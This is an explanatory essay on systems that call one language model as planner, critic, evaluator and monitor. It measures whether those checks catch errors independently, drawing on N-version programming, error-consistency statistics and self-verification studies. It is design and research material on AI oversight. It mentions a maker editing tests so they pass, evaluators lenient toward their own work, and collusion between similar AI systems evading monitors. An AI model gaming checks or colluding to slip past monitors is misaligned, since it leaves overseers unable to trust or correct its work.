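# One Language Model in Several Roles: Planner, Critic, Evaluator and Monitor, and Whether the Checks Are Independent

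## How one model fills several roles

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Many systems call such a model several times during one task. The planner call draws up a plan, the critic call looks for faults, the evaluator call scores the result, and the monitor call decides whether an action may go ahead. Often the same model fills all of these roles. Whether each role is a separate safeguard depends on what differs between the calls, although the separate names may lead people buying or inspecting the system to count them that way.

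### What a model call is

A model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers learned in training, billions of them in larger models. They stay the same until the developer trains the model again. To use the model, a program sends it a context, which is all the text the model reads in one call, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the results of tools such as a web search. The model uses its weights and the context to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws an end marker. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, the same context can produce different answers on different calls.

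A call to the model draws an output *y* from a distribution P(*y* | *c*, *w*), where *c* is the context and *w* the weights. A role is a job that a call receives through its instructions, context and permissions (the files and tools that the surrounding program lets it use). Assigning a new role changes *c* but not *w*.

An ordinary call does not change the model's weights. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the program resends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, with each call. In longer tasks the program keeps plans and progress notes in files and copies them into the next context. Addy Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes an agent (a model that a program calls in a loop, with tools) as "amnesiac", with its record kept in the file system. A builder can therefore closely control what a critic reads about the planner's work, but can change the critic's weights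 only by using another model.

### One coding task through four calls

Suppose a company requests a function that computes monthly bills for a subscription costing 30 euros a month. It specifies that customers who join or leave partway through a month pay only for the days they were customers. An ordinary program calls the language model, copies text from one call to the next, and applies the rules for repeating and stopping.

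The planner's context holds the request and an instruction to write a specification and a first version of the code. (Larger systems give the coding to a separate call.) The planner writes a specification that says to divide the monthly price by 30 to get a daily rate, then multiply by the number of active days. The specification includes one test, which checks that a customer who is active for all of April owes 30.00 euros. The planner then writes about ten lines of code.

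The critic is a new call to the model. Its context contains the request, the specification, the code and an instruction to list faults without repairing them. It lists one fault, which is that the code subtracts the joining date from the last date and so loses a day. Someone who joins on 16 April and stays to the end of the month has 15 active days, but the code bills 14. The program sends this fault back to the planner, which returns corrected code, and another critic call checks it. The loop ends when the critic lists no faults, or after three rounds.

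The evaluator's context contains the request, the specification, the corrected code and a scale from 1 to 10. The program accepts code that scores 8 or more and sends anything lower back to the planner with the evaluator's reasons. Here the score is 9, and the evaluator's stated reason is that the code follows the specification and gives the right figures for April.

Before anything runs, the planner proposes a command that would try the function on the live customer database. The monitor receives the request, the command and a list of permitted actions, and must answer "allow", "block" or "ask a person". It blocks the command because the request did not cover live records. The planner then proposes the same trial on a copy of the data, a new monitor call allows it, and the task ends.

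A customer who subscribes for all of January now gets a bill for 31 euros on a 30-euro subscription, and the February bill is 28 euros outside leap years. The planner chose a thirty-day month, the critic and the evaluator compared the code with a specification that contained that choice, and the monitor had no instruction to check arithmetic. The critic found a real fault and the monitor stopped a risky command, but all three checks missed the mistake in the plan.

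Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), by Prithvi Rajasekaran, describes a similar working system that uses Anthropic's model Claude as planner, generator (the role that writes the code) and evaluator. The planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, and the generator built one feature at a time in stages called sprints. The evaluator then clicked through the running application with Playwright, a browser-automation tool, and graded each sprint on several criteria. If the grade on any criterion was below the threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received detailed feedback.

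The roles communicated through files. Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the generator and evaluator revised this "contract" until they agreed. One contract, for the level editor of a game-making program, had 27 criteria. This much detail gives the evaluator plenty to test, but the contract also defines what counts as finished. If both roles accept a misreading of the request in the contract, the later tests may not catch it.

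### Five degrees of separation

In the billing task, the planner call is the maker and the other three calls are checkers. The table lists five degrees to which a builder can separate maker from checker. A system can combine them.

| Separation | What changes | What maker and checker still share |
|---|---|---|
| Different instructions only | A new message in the same conversation asks for faults, a score or a safety verdict | Weights, permissions and the whole conversation, including the maker's reasons |
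| Fresh context | The checker is a new call that receives the work without the conversation behind it | Weights, permissions and every document that the program passes on |
| Restricted information and permissions | The program withholds chosen documents and limits what each role can read, edit or run | Weights and the original request |
| Different weights | Another model does the checking | The documents passed on, and whatever the two models' training had in common |
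| Outside program | Software that is not a language model, such as a test runner or a proof checker, gives the verdict | The tests or rules, if the maker's model wrote them |

If only the instructions changed between roles, the critic would read the thirty-day month together with the planner's reasons for it, and the instruction to find faults would be a line or two at the end of a long text written as if the matter were settled. In the example, each call had a fresh context, so the planner's reasons were not carried over. The number 30 was still in the specification, however, and code that divides by 30 matches it.

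Rajasekaran distinguishes two ways of shortening a conversation. In a context reset, a new agent starts from an empty context and a handoff file. In compaction, the same agent carries on with a summary in place of the earlier conversation. Compaction does not give a fresh context, and the summary can carry the maker's view of its work into the check. The resets in Anthropic's earlier system also served a purpose unrelated to checking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets. Anyone who relies on a reset to give the checker a fresh context should therefore make sure it is kept when the system is simplified.

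Restricting information addresses the January fault more directly. A checker that receives the request and the code, but not the specification, has to work out what a January customer owes. It may calculate 30 euros and report the discrepancy, or it may assume a thirty-day month again, because its weights are the same ones that produced that reading the first time. Restricting permissions guards against a different problem, where the maker edits the tests to make them pass without repairing the code.

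A second model with different weights is more likely to reach a different interpretation, but treating a month as thirty days is common enough that both models may well have learned it from similar text. Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), an essay on systems of many specialised models, describes cross-checking between "diverse models from different groups" as a source of robustness.

An outside program can settle the matter by running the code, without relying on any model's opinion of it. The program computes a full-month customer's bill for each of the twelve months and compares it with 30.00 euros, and eight months fail. But someone has to think of that test. The planner's test covered only April, so running it would have caught the missing day but not the assumption that every month has thirty days.

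Rajasekaran's evaluator combined two of these arrangements, with Playwright supplying facts about the running application and Claude giving the verdict. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then gave reasons why they were minor and approved the work. It had better evidence but was still lenient in judging the faults.

### Better work and safer oversight

Builders add the extra calls in the hope of better work. Rajasekaran found that agents grading their own output tended to praise it even when a person could see it was mediocre. Moving the judging to a separate agent did not by itself remove the leniency, but making that agent sceptical was far easier than making the generator critical of its own work. Rajasekaran made the evaluator sceptical over several rounds by reading its logs, finding points of disagreement with its verdicts and rewriting its instructions. Some of the finished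 evaluator's judgement therefore came from a person, through the instructions in its context.

Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request for a game-making program to a single agent and to the full system, both on Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the games in it did not respond to the controls. The full system's games ran and responded, though they were unpolished. The full system cost more than 20 times as much to run.

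The comparison covers one request, judged by the person who built the system. The full system also had a planner that expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the evaluator. In related experiments on web design, the generator also received the grading criteria, and even its first drafts, before any feedback, were noticeably better than those of a model with no such prompting. Rajasekaran attributed this to the wording of the criteria. Some of the improvement that seems to come from a separate evaluator can therefore come from better instructions to the generator.

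The evaluator's value also depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran reduced it to one pass at the end of a build and called it unnecessary overhead for tasks the generator handled well alone. It still helped on harder builds, such as a music program where it found, among other gaps, a recording button that captured no sound.

The more ambitious hope is safer oversight. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) proposes organising advanced AI capabilities as an "open agency", meaning an institution with a division of labour. Much earlier writing on AI safety had pictured a single agent that holds its own goals, forms plans out of sight and acts on them. In an open agency, generative models propose a variety of plans and critics help to compare them. Task agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under schedules and budgets, while monitoring and evaluation guide its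 revision. People choose among the plans with advice from AI systems, as Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) spells out. In the billing loop, a score of 8 takes the place of a person's decision.

Drexler argued that this arrangement limits what an unreliable model can do, without claiming that the models in these roles would be reliable. A model has to output its plan as a description that other parts of the system can act on, so critics and people can examine it, and a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Most proposals are discarded anyway, so a bad one does little harm. Acting in small steps under a budget leaves time to notice a mistake and revise. Drexler concluded that such measures can make imperfect alignment techniques (methods for getting models to behave as people intend) more effective and failures less catastrophic. Drexler's later *Framework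 for a Hypercapable World* makes the stronger claim that trustworthiness comes from the structure, without a guarantee that every component is reliable.

Drexler wrote that the proposal describes "roles and relationships, not the systems that fill those roles", and that large, highly capable models could in principle perform any or all of them. In a March 2023 follow-up on what he called role architectures, he considered using a single model in all the roles, with only the prompts differing where the roles are similar. But the original proposal relies on "diverse, independent" evaluation to select plans and to monitor them, and the 2025 essay on trust lists similarity among the conditions that make collusion between AI systems easier. Using one model in every role therefore fits the proposal as written, but provides the diversity it relies on only if changing the prompt is enough to produce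 it.

The discussion under Drexler's post had the same gap. One reader objected that a system of mostly aligned parts may not be aligned as a whole, because pressures such as the competition for a larger budget act on the whole system. Another answered that the system could silently put the same question to 10 or 20 other models and compare their plans to expose a deceptive one. The reader compared that model to a prisoner whose story must match those of strangers with little shared background. Twenty calls to one model would not provide the same check, because they share the same background.

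Suppose three checks each miss one fault in ten. If their misses are independent, one fault in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same faults, one in ten gets past, and the second and third checks use more compute without catching anything new. The rate for a one-model system could be anywhere between these figures. A diagram of the system would show the same four roles in every case, so it can't show whether each role adds a new judgement or repeats the same one.

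## What an independent check is and how to measure it

A check can be independent in its errors, in its information or in its aims, and people often use the word without saying which they mean. Errors are independent when a mistake by the maker on an item does not change the probability that the checker also gets it wrong. Information is independent when the checker works from material that the maker did not write, choose or summarise. Aims are independent when nothing in the checker's task depends on the work being accepted. A model call's aim comes mostly from its instructions, but training also shapes what the model tends to do under any instruction, and all roles with the same weights share those tendencies.

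Two clerks can make independent errors even when they have the same incentives and information. Suppose they share a bonus for every invoice that goes out by Friday and work from the same price list. One sometimes transposes digits and the other sometimes skips a line, so they rarely make mistakes on the same invoice, and each can usefully check the other's arithmetic. But neither would catch a wrong price on the list. A claim that errors are independent therefore has to specify the kind of error.

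A model that answers a question a second time, without its first answer in the context, has independent information, but it may still make the same errors. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested this with six small vision-language models (language models that also read images) on questions about medical images. They took answers they knew to be wrong and had the same model solve each question again without seeing the wrong answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it.

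Instructions can easily give model calls opposed aims. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which an advocate call quotes evidence on a claim, a challenger call looks for counter-evidence in the same passages, and an auditor call judges what each quotation establishes. Ordinary code then issues a verdict or abstains. In an early run on 100 claims, one small model filled every role. The procedure decided 50 claims and got 22 wrong. The same model also got all 22 wrong when it judged them in a single call. Those single-call judgments were wrong on half of the 50 claims, so if the two sets of errors were independent, only about 11 of the 22 would be expected to overlap.

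The overlap was weaker but still large in the main run, which used 300 claims with better evidence. The one-model procedure gave 36 wrong verdicts, and only 7 were on claims the single judge got right. If the errors had been independent, about 26 would have been. Some of this overlap may come from claims that would be hard for any model. Either way, instructing the challenger to look for counter-evidence did not make the procedure's errors independent of the single judge's.

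A builder can learn much about each call's information and aims by reading the system's code, which shows what documents the call receives and what it must do with them. The builder has to run a test to find out whether the calls' errors coincide.

### What repeated checks let through

Let *e* be the share of outputs the maker gets wrong, and *m* the share of those errors a checker misses. After one check, undetected errors make up *e* · *m* of all outputs. If each further check misses errors independently of the earlier ones, the share after *k* checks is *e* · *m*ᵏ. For example, if the maker errs 20% of the time and each check misses 30% of the errors, undetected errors make up 6% of outputs after one check, 1.8% after two and about 0.5% after three.

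This multiplication breaks down if some errors are invisible to the checker however often it looks. The thirty-day month in the billing example could be one of these, since a model that has learned to treat a month as thirty days may pass it in every fresh context. Let *s* be the share of errors of this kind. They pass every check, and only the remaining 1 − *s* get fewer with each look:

share of outputs that are wrong and pass *k* checks = *e* · (*s* + (1 − *s*) · *m*ᵏ)

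Here *m* is the miss rate on errors the checker can detect. The table uses *e* = 0.20, *m* = 0.30 and *s* = 0.5.

| Number of checks | Wrong outputs let through, independent misses | Wrong outputs let through, half the errors invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 13% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| Very many | close to 0% | 10% |

As *k* grows, *m*ᵏ shrinks towards zero and the error rate approaches a floor of *e* · *s*, which in the example is 0.20 × 0.5, or 10%. The first check already brings the rate down to 13%, so all later checks together can remove at most three more percentage points. Only a better maker (a lower *e*) or a checker with fewer blind spots (a lower *s*) can lower the floor. With the same *m*, a checker blind to only a fifth of the errors would bring the rate down to 8.8% in one check, lower than any number of the original checks could.

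Adding checks also means rejecting more correct outputs. If each of three checks wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs, and these false rejections are independent, the three together reject about 14% of correct outputs.

A builder can estimate *s* by running the checker twice, in fresh contexts, on outputs already known to be wrong. In the example, a single check passes 65% of them, because it passes all of the invisible half and 30% of the rest. Both checks pass 54.5%. Someone who had measured only the 65% and assumed independence would have squared it and expected 42%. With *M*₁ for the share that one check passes and *M*₂ for the share that both pass, the two unknowns follow:

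*m* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / (1 − *M*₁) = 0.105 / 0.35 = 0.30

*s* = 1 − (1 − *M*₁) / (1 − *m*) = 1 − 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5

A third run tests the estimate, since about 51% of the wrong outputs should pass all three checks.

Real errors range from easy to hard to see, so multiplying average miss rates underestimates how many errors get through. If a checker misses half of the errors 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, its average miss rate is 30%. Two checks then miss 13% of the errors and three miss 6.3%, while multiplying the average would give 9% and 2.7%. Adding checks can still bring the miss rate close to zero, but each further check catches a smaller share of the remaining errors than the average miss rate would suggest.

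### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and a vote decides the output. If the versions fail independently, the chance that the whole system fails drops roughly with the Nth power of one version's failure rate. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

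Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, but could consult any reference books. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set could have filtered out faults that the programs had in common.

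Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. For every input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a heavily tested reference program and counted any discrepancy as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

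One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected from their separate failure rates if they failed independently. Shared teaching does not easily explain this. Many of the common faults were misunderstandings of the mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases at limited precision. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a line, two of them can be on the same side of the third or on opposite sides. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists ambiguous specifications among the causes of the shared failures, but Knight and Leveson rejected that explanation because an earlier experiment had exposed the ambiguities in the specification and they had rewritten it.

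About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that compilers and tests remove individual slips but leave common misconceptions. The formula above shows the second effect. Half of the maker's errors were invisible to the checker at the start, but invisible errors make up 77% of the errors that survive one check and 92% after two.

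The result started a long dispute. The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who helped originate N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that the experiment used a casual process, classroom programmers, too little testing and too small a problem, and that a rigorous method would have eliminated most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs in six languages, in which identical faults were rare.

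Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after their first paper. They reported that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates had been published. More importantly, they argued, the critics had counted identical faults and had not tested whether failures coincided. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a vote depends only on the programs' outputs. Knight and Leveson added that a NASA-led group, using 20 programs from four universities, had reached the same conclusion about independence. This is one side's account, but its argument for counting failures rather than faults is hard to dispute.

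Redundancy greatly reduced failures in the experiment. According to the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply, the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a vote among three programs failed on about 40. If programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. It would therefore be a mistake to install three versions and assume they are as reliable as independent ones. Knight and Leveson never claimed that redundancy is useless, and they limited their conclusion to the one application they had tested.

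A small test cannot establish that coincident failures are negligible. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Similarly, a model-based checker that catches all 300 known errors in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 1%.

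The 27 programmers were different people who worked separately. Two calls to one model use the same weights, so there is less reason to assume they are independent.

### Being wrong on the same items

A count of coincident failures is hard to compare across pairs, because judges that are often wrong will coincide often by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, dealt with this by adapting Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between raters. They called the result error consistency. Two judges answer the same items, someone scores every answer as right or wrong, and

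kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two judges agree here when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the agreement expected by chance is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Kappa is 0 when their errors coincide as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they err on exactly the same items.

The table shows two invented pairs of judges on 100 items each.

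| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 90 |
| Only the first wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy of each judge | 75% | 95% |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 62.5% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.73 | −0.05 |

For pair A, the expected agreement is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.625) / 0.375 = 0.73. Raw agreement is 90% in both pairs. In pair A, the second judge repeats 20 of the first judge's 25 errors. In pair B, the judges are never wrong on the same case, and they agree often only because both are usually right. If a supplier reports only that two models "agree on 90% of cases", the buyer learns almost nothing about whether one can check the other.

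Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) gave kappa a more concrete meaning in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If two judges are equally accurate, kappa is the share of outcomes that the second would have to copy from the first, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed overlap. Pair A behaves as if the second judge copied 73 of its 100 outcomes, though it need not have copied any. Geirhos and colleagues found that image-recognition networks with different architectures, all trained on the same image collection, made strikingly consistent errors, although their consistency with human observers was close to chance.

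This interpretation of kappa assumes that the maker and checker have similar accuracies. Suppose the maker is right on 95 of 100 items and the checker would be right on 75, and that the checker is also wrong on all five items the maker gets wrong. The checker is useless for catching this maker's errors, but kappa is only 0.27 because the checker is also wrong on 20 items that the maker gets right. If either model makes no errors, kappa is 0 whatever the other does. Therefore, a low kappa should not be treated as evidence of independence without also checking the two accuracies.

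Kappa is also a noisy measure. Klein and colleagues calculated that its 95% confidence interval can span 0.2 even with 400 items, and is wider when accuracies are close to 0 or 100%. They recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing many samples of the same size from the tested items, with replacement, recalculating kappa for each, and reporting the range that holds the middle 95% of the values. A kappa that is 0.05 lower on a hundred items is therefore a poor reason to choose one checker over another.

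Finally, kappa counts two wrong answers as alike even if they differ. This matters because a program can detect that two judges gave different answers and refer the case to a person, but it cannot detect that both gave the same wrong answer. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore reported the share of identical wrong verdicts alongside kappa. Kappa between the different models they used as single judges ranged from 0.28 to 0.78.

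### A checker that has read the answer

In all of this, both judges answer the question themselves, whereas most checkers in a review process read the maker's answer and accept or reject it.

Scoring those verdicts as right or wrong and putting them into the same formula does not work, because a checker that accepts the work is right when the maker is right and wrong when the maker is wrong. The measured agreement therefore equals the acceptance rate. A checker that accepted everything would have a kappa of 1, even if it never read the work.

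A kappa from separate answers is still useful because it gives an idea of how often the checker would have made the maker's mistake on its own. But reading the maker's answer can change the outcome in either direction. A checker that would have solved the problem correctly alone may accept a wrong answer because the explanation sounds confident, and one that would have made the same mistake may notice the error because the answer visibly contradicts itself.

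The direct measure is the own-error miss rate, which is the share of a model's own wrong outputs that it passes when acting as checker. The tester collects outputs the model has just produced, establishes independently of the model which are wrong, and gives those to the checker in the form it would receive in use. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average, even though each check ran in a fresh context. The false-reject rate has to be reported with the miss rate, because a checker that rejected everything would have a miss rate of zero.

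A checker with a high own-error miss rate may miss errors often no matter who made them, in which case stricter instructions or better evidence might help. Or it may miss its own errors more often than other makers' errors, in which case a model with different weights might do better. To tell which, the tester needs the same checker's miss rate on other makers' errors that are about equally hard to find.

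The condition about difficulty is easy to overlook. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking the individual steps of mathematical solutions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 were both worst at finding errors in Gemini's solutions. Part of the explanation may be that a strong model's mistakes are hard for anyone to spot, so Gemini's poor result on its own solutions may not be entirely due to a blind spot for its own work. Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

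The same problem complicates a larger comparison, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025). Among its 21 models, those that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. This could mean that stronger models are worse at catching errors in reasoning like their own. But stronger models also get fewer easy questions wrong, so their own errors are harder to catch on average. The paper's averages do not separate the two explanations.

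Having two models each check their own work and the other's helps show whether they are especially likely to miss their own errors. Suppose model A misses 60% of its own errors and 40% of model B's. If B misses 55% of A's errors and 35% of its own, both checkers miss 20 points more of A's errors than of B's, so A's errors are harder to find and neither model is especially bad at checking its own work. If B instead misses 40% of A's errors and 60% of its own, each model misses 20 points more of its own errors than of the other's. Subtracting each model's miss rate on the other's errors from its miss rate on its own, then averaging the two results, cancels out how lenient each checker is and how hard each model's errors are to find, at least if these effects are additive.

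Jin and colleagues carried out a full version of this test. Each of their six models judged the wrong answers of all six, with the same instructions, in a fresh context and with no indication of which model had produced each answer. They then used a statistical model to adjust for how lenient each checker was overall and how hard each maker's errors were to catch in general. All six checkers were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those odds, a checker that would miss half of another model's errors would miss about 70% to 90% of its own.

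These were small models working on medical images, where checking an answer may require almost the same visual judgement as producing it. The size of the effect may be quite different for a large model reviewing code. The same method would work there, since it needs only a set of wrong outputs from at least two models and a way to establish, independently of the models, that those outputs are wrong.

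## Planner: making a plan and checking it

The planner call comes first, so its mistakes can carry into every later call. If a checker judges the work against the plan, it may approve work based on the planner's misreading of the task, even when the checker has different weights, a fresh context and instructions to find fault.

### What the planner hands over

A planner call receives the request, a description of the available tools and permissions, and often some rules or solved examples. It returns text that other calls or programs will act on. A complete handoff contains the steps in order, the constraints on carrying them out, and success criteria for recognising finished work. In the billing task, the planner's handoff contained two steps and one success criterion, the April test, but no constraint about the live database.

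Some planners also write a check for each step. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) compared these checks with generic ones. The planner's checks generally accepted fewer failed steps because they were more specific, but they also rejected more correct work on some tasks, particularly on two coding benchmarks.

The surrounding program decides when to call the planner again. In the billing loop, it does so when any of the three checkers objects. A system that acts step by step can react sooner. *As Expected?* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes down the result it expects from an action, and a verifier call then compares this expectation with what happened. Execution stops if the two are inconsistent. Actions that only gather information skip the comparison. In one test, the same model carried out the task and served as verifier.

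This catches unexpected results, such as a missing file or a command that had no effect. It would not catch the thirty-day month, because the planner predicts a January bill of 31 euros and the program produces the same amount, so execution continues.

### A misreading that every check inherits

The critic and the evaluator in the billing task could read the original request, but only the specification gave a rule for converting a monthly price to a daily one, so it in effect became the standard for checking the code. A stricter critic would have compared the code with the specification more carefully and approved the code with more confidence.

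Suppose the planner misreads the request in 4% of tasks, and the code has some other fault in a further 16%. Three checkers compare the code with the plan, and each independently misses 30% of the coding faults. After all three checks, coding faults remain in about 0.4% of tasks and misreadings still in 4%, so about nine in ten of the surviving errors come from the plan. The misreadings are the invisible share *s* in the earlier formula, here a fifth of all errors before checking. The checkers can't detect them because they judge the code against the plan, and models with different weights would not help if they did the same.

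Checking a plan means asking whether it would work under the rules as written and whether it answers the request. Most planning experiments measure only the first, because a program can determine it exactly.

### GPT-4 as planner and checker

The best-known experiments date from 2023 and early 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4. Several of them used Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which a hand moves one block at a time until the stacks match a goal. Every action has preconditions. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on the block. A program called VAL follows a plan action by action, checking each precondition, and then checks whether the final arrangement meets the goal.

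In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. One call wrote a plan, and another judged it against the rules and the problem. If the second call rejected the plan, GPT-4 received the feedback and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 40 problems with a single attempt, 55 with self-critique and 88 when VAL checked the plans. Valmeekam and colleagues noted that some of the gain from 40 to 55 may have come from the extra attempts rather than the critique.

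The self-critique loop ended with 45 invalid plans, and GPT-4 had accepted 38 of them, or 84%. This figure overstates how often GPT-4 accepts an invalid plan in a single check, because the loop stops at the first plan it accepts, so most final plans are accepted ones. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 check 500 separate Blocksworld plans, and it accepted 64 of the 345 invalid ones, or 18.6%.

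Letting a planner retry until the checker accepts a plan raises the chance of accepting an invalid one. If the planner produces *n* invalid plans in a row and each check independently accepts an invalid plan with probability *a*, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ. With 15 invalid plans, that chance is about 95% if *a* = 0.186 and 14% even if *a* = 0.01. A system that allows retries therefore needs a much lower false-accept rate than a system that checks a single plan.

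The opposite failure occurred in graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, found that GPT-4 solved 16 of 100 small graphs in one attempt, only one with self-critique, and about 40 with an exact checker. In 40 of the self-critique runs, GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point, but the checking call never marked it correct, usually because it reported clashes that did not exist. In the one run that succeeded, the loop happened to reach its limit on rounds just after GPT-4 produced a correct colouring.

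The 2024 experiments added the Game of 24, where the goal is to combine four numbers to make 24, and Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with misleading names for its actions and objects.

| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Exact checker names the first error | 15 fresh attempts, exact checker picks | GPT-4's false accepts | GPT-4's false rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
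| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

The two tasks with the lowest false-accept rates also have false-reject rates above 95%, because GPT-4 rejected almost every answer on them, right or wrong.

Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a checker that recognises a correct one, since new attempts without feedback did about as well as attempts guided by detailed criticism. The Blocksworld results fit this conclusion less well than those from the other tasks. With an exact checker, accuracy there was 60% when the feedback was only "wrong" and 87% when it identified the first error. On 100 problems, that difference is too large to be due to chance.

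### What newer models do

Later work overturned the general conclusion that language models cannot check their own plans. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of loop with models from 2024. On 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% in one attempt and 85.5% with self-critique. A majority vote over five critiques raised this to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with VAL as the checker.

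Most of the improvement came from the critic's instructions, which required the model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, decide whether they held, and write out the resulting state. Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of these instructions, using 1,000 slightly larger problems on which about 56% of first plans were correct. After ten rounds of revision, accuracy was 79.5% with the full instructions, 74.4% without the domain's rules, and 64.0% with the step-by-step procedure also removed. When the prompt no longer included the instruction to verify each action, accuracy was 57.5%, hardly better than with no critique.

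Some of GPT-4's poor results may therefore have come from its instructions. The two studies are hard to compare directly, because Bohnet and colleagues used a different model and gave the planner 16 solved examples, while Valmeekam and colleagues gave one. False accepts also remained the most common error. On problems with three to seven blocks, the planner reached 79.5% on the test set with self-critique and 92.7% with VAL.

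The critic in these experiments had an advantage over the critic in the billing task because the rules of Blocksworld are complete and came from outside the planner. The critic only had to apply them.

Applying known rules is now nearly routine for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 whether plans from PlanBench, a widely used set of planning problems, were valid. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the older GPT-4o. Their figures imply that GPT-5 accepted about one invalid plan in 200. But GPT-5 had not just written these plans itself, so the result doesn't measure how often it misses its own errors.

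Planning itself has improved just as much. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without tools, GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The best conventional planning program, a winner at the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 234 within its 30-minute limit. When random strings replaced every meaningful name, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 and GPT-5 solved 152.

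Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with VAL and discarded those that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of the 360 tasks unsolved. Because VAL did the checking, the results don't show how often the model would have accepted its own invalid plans. A builder working on tasks this difficult would still need to measure that rate.

### LLM-Modulo and outside verifiers

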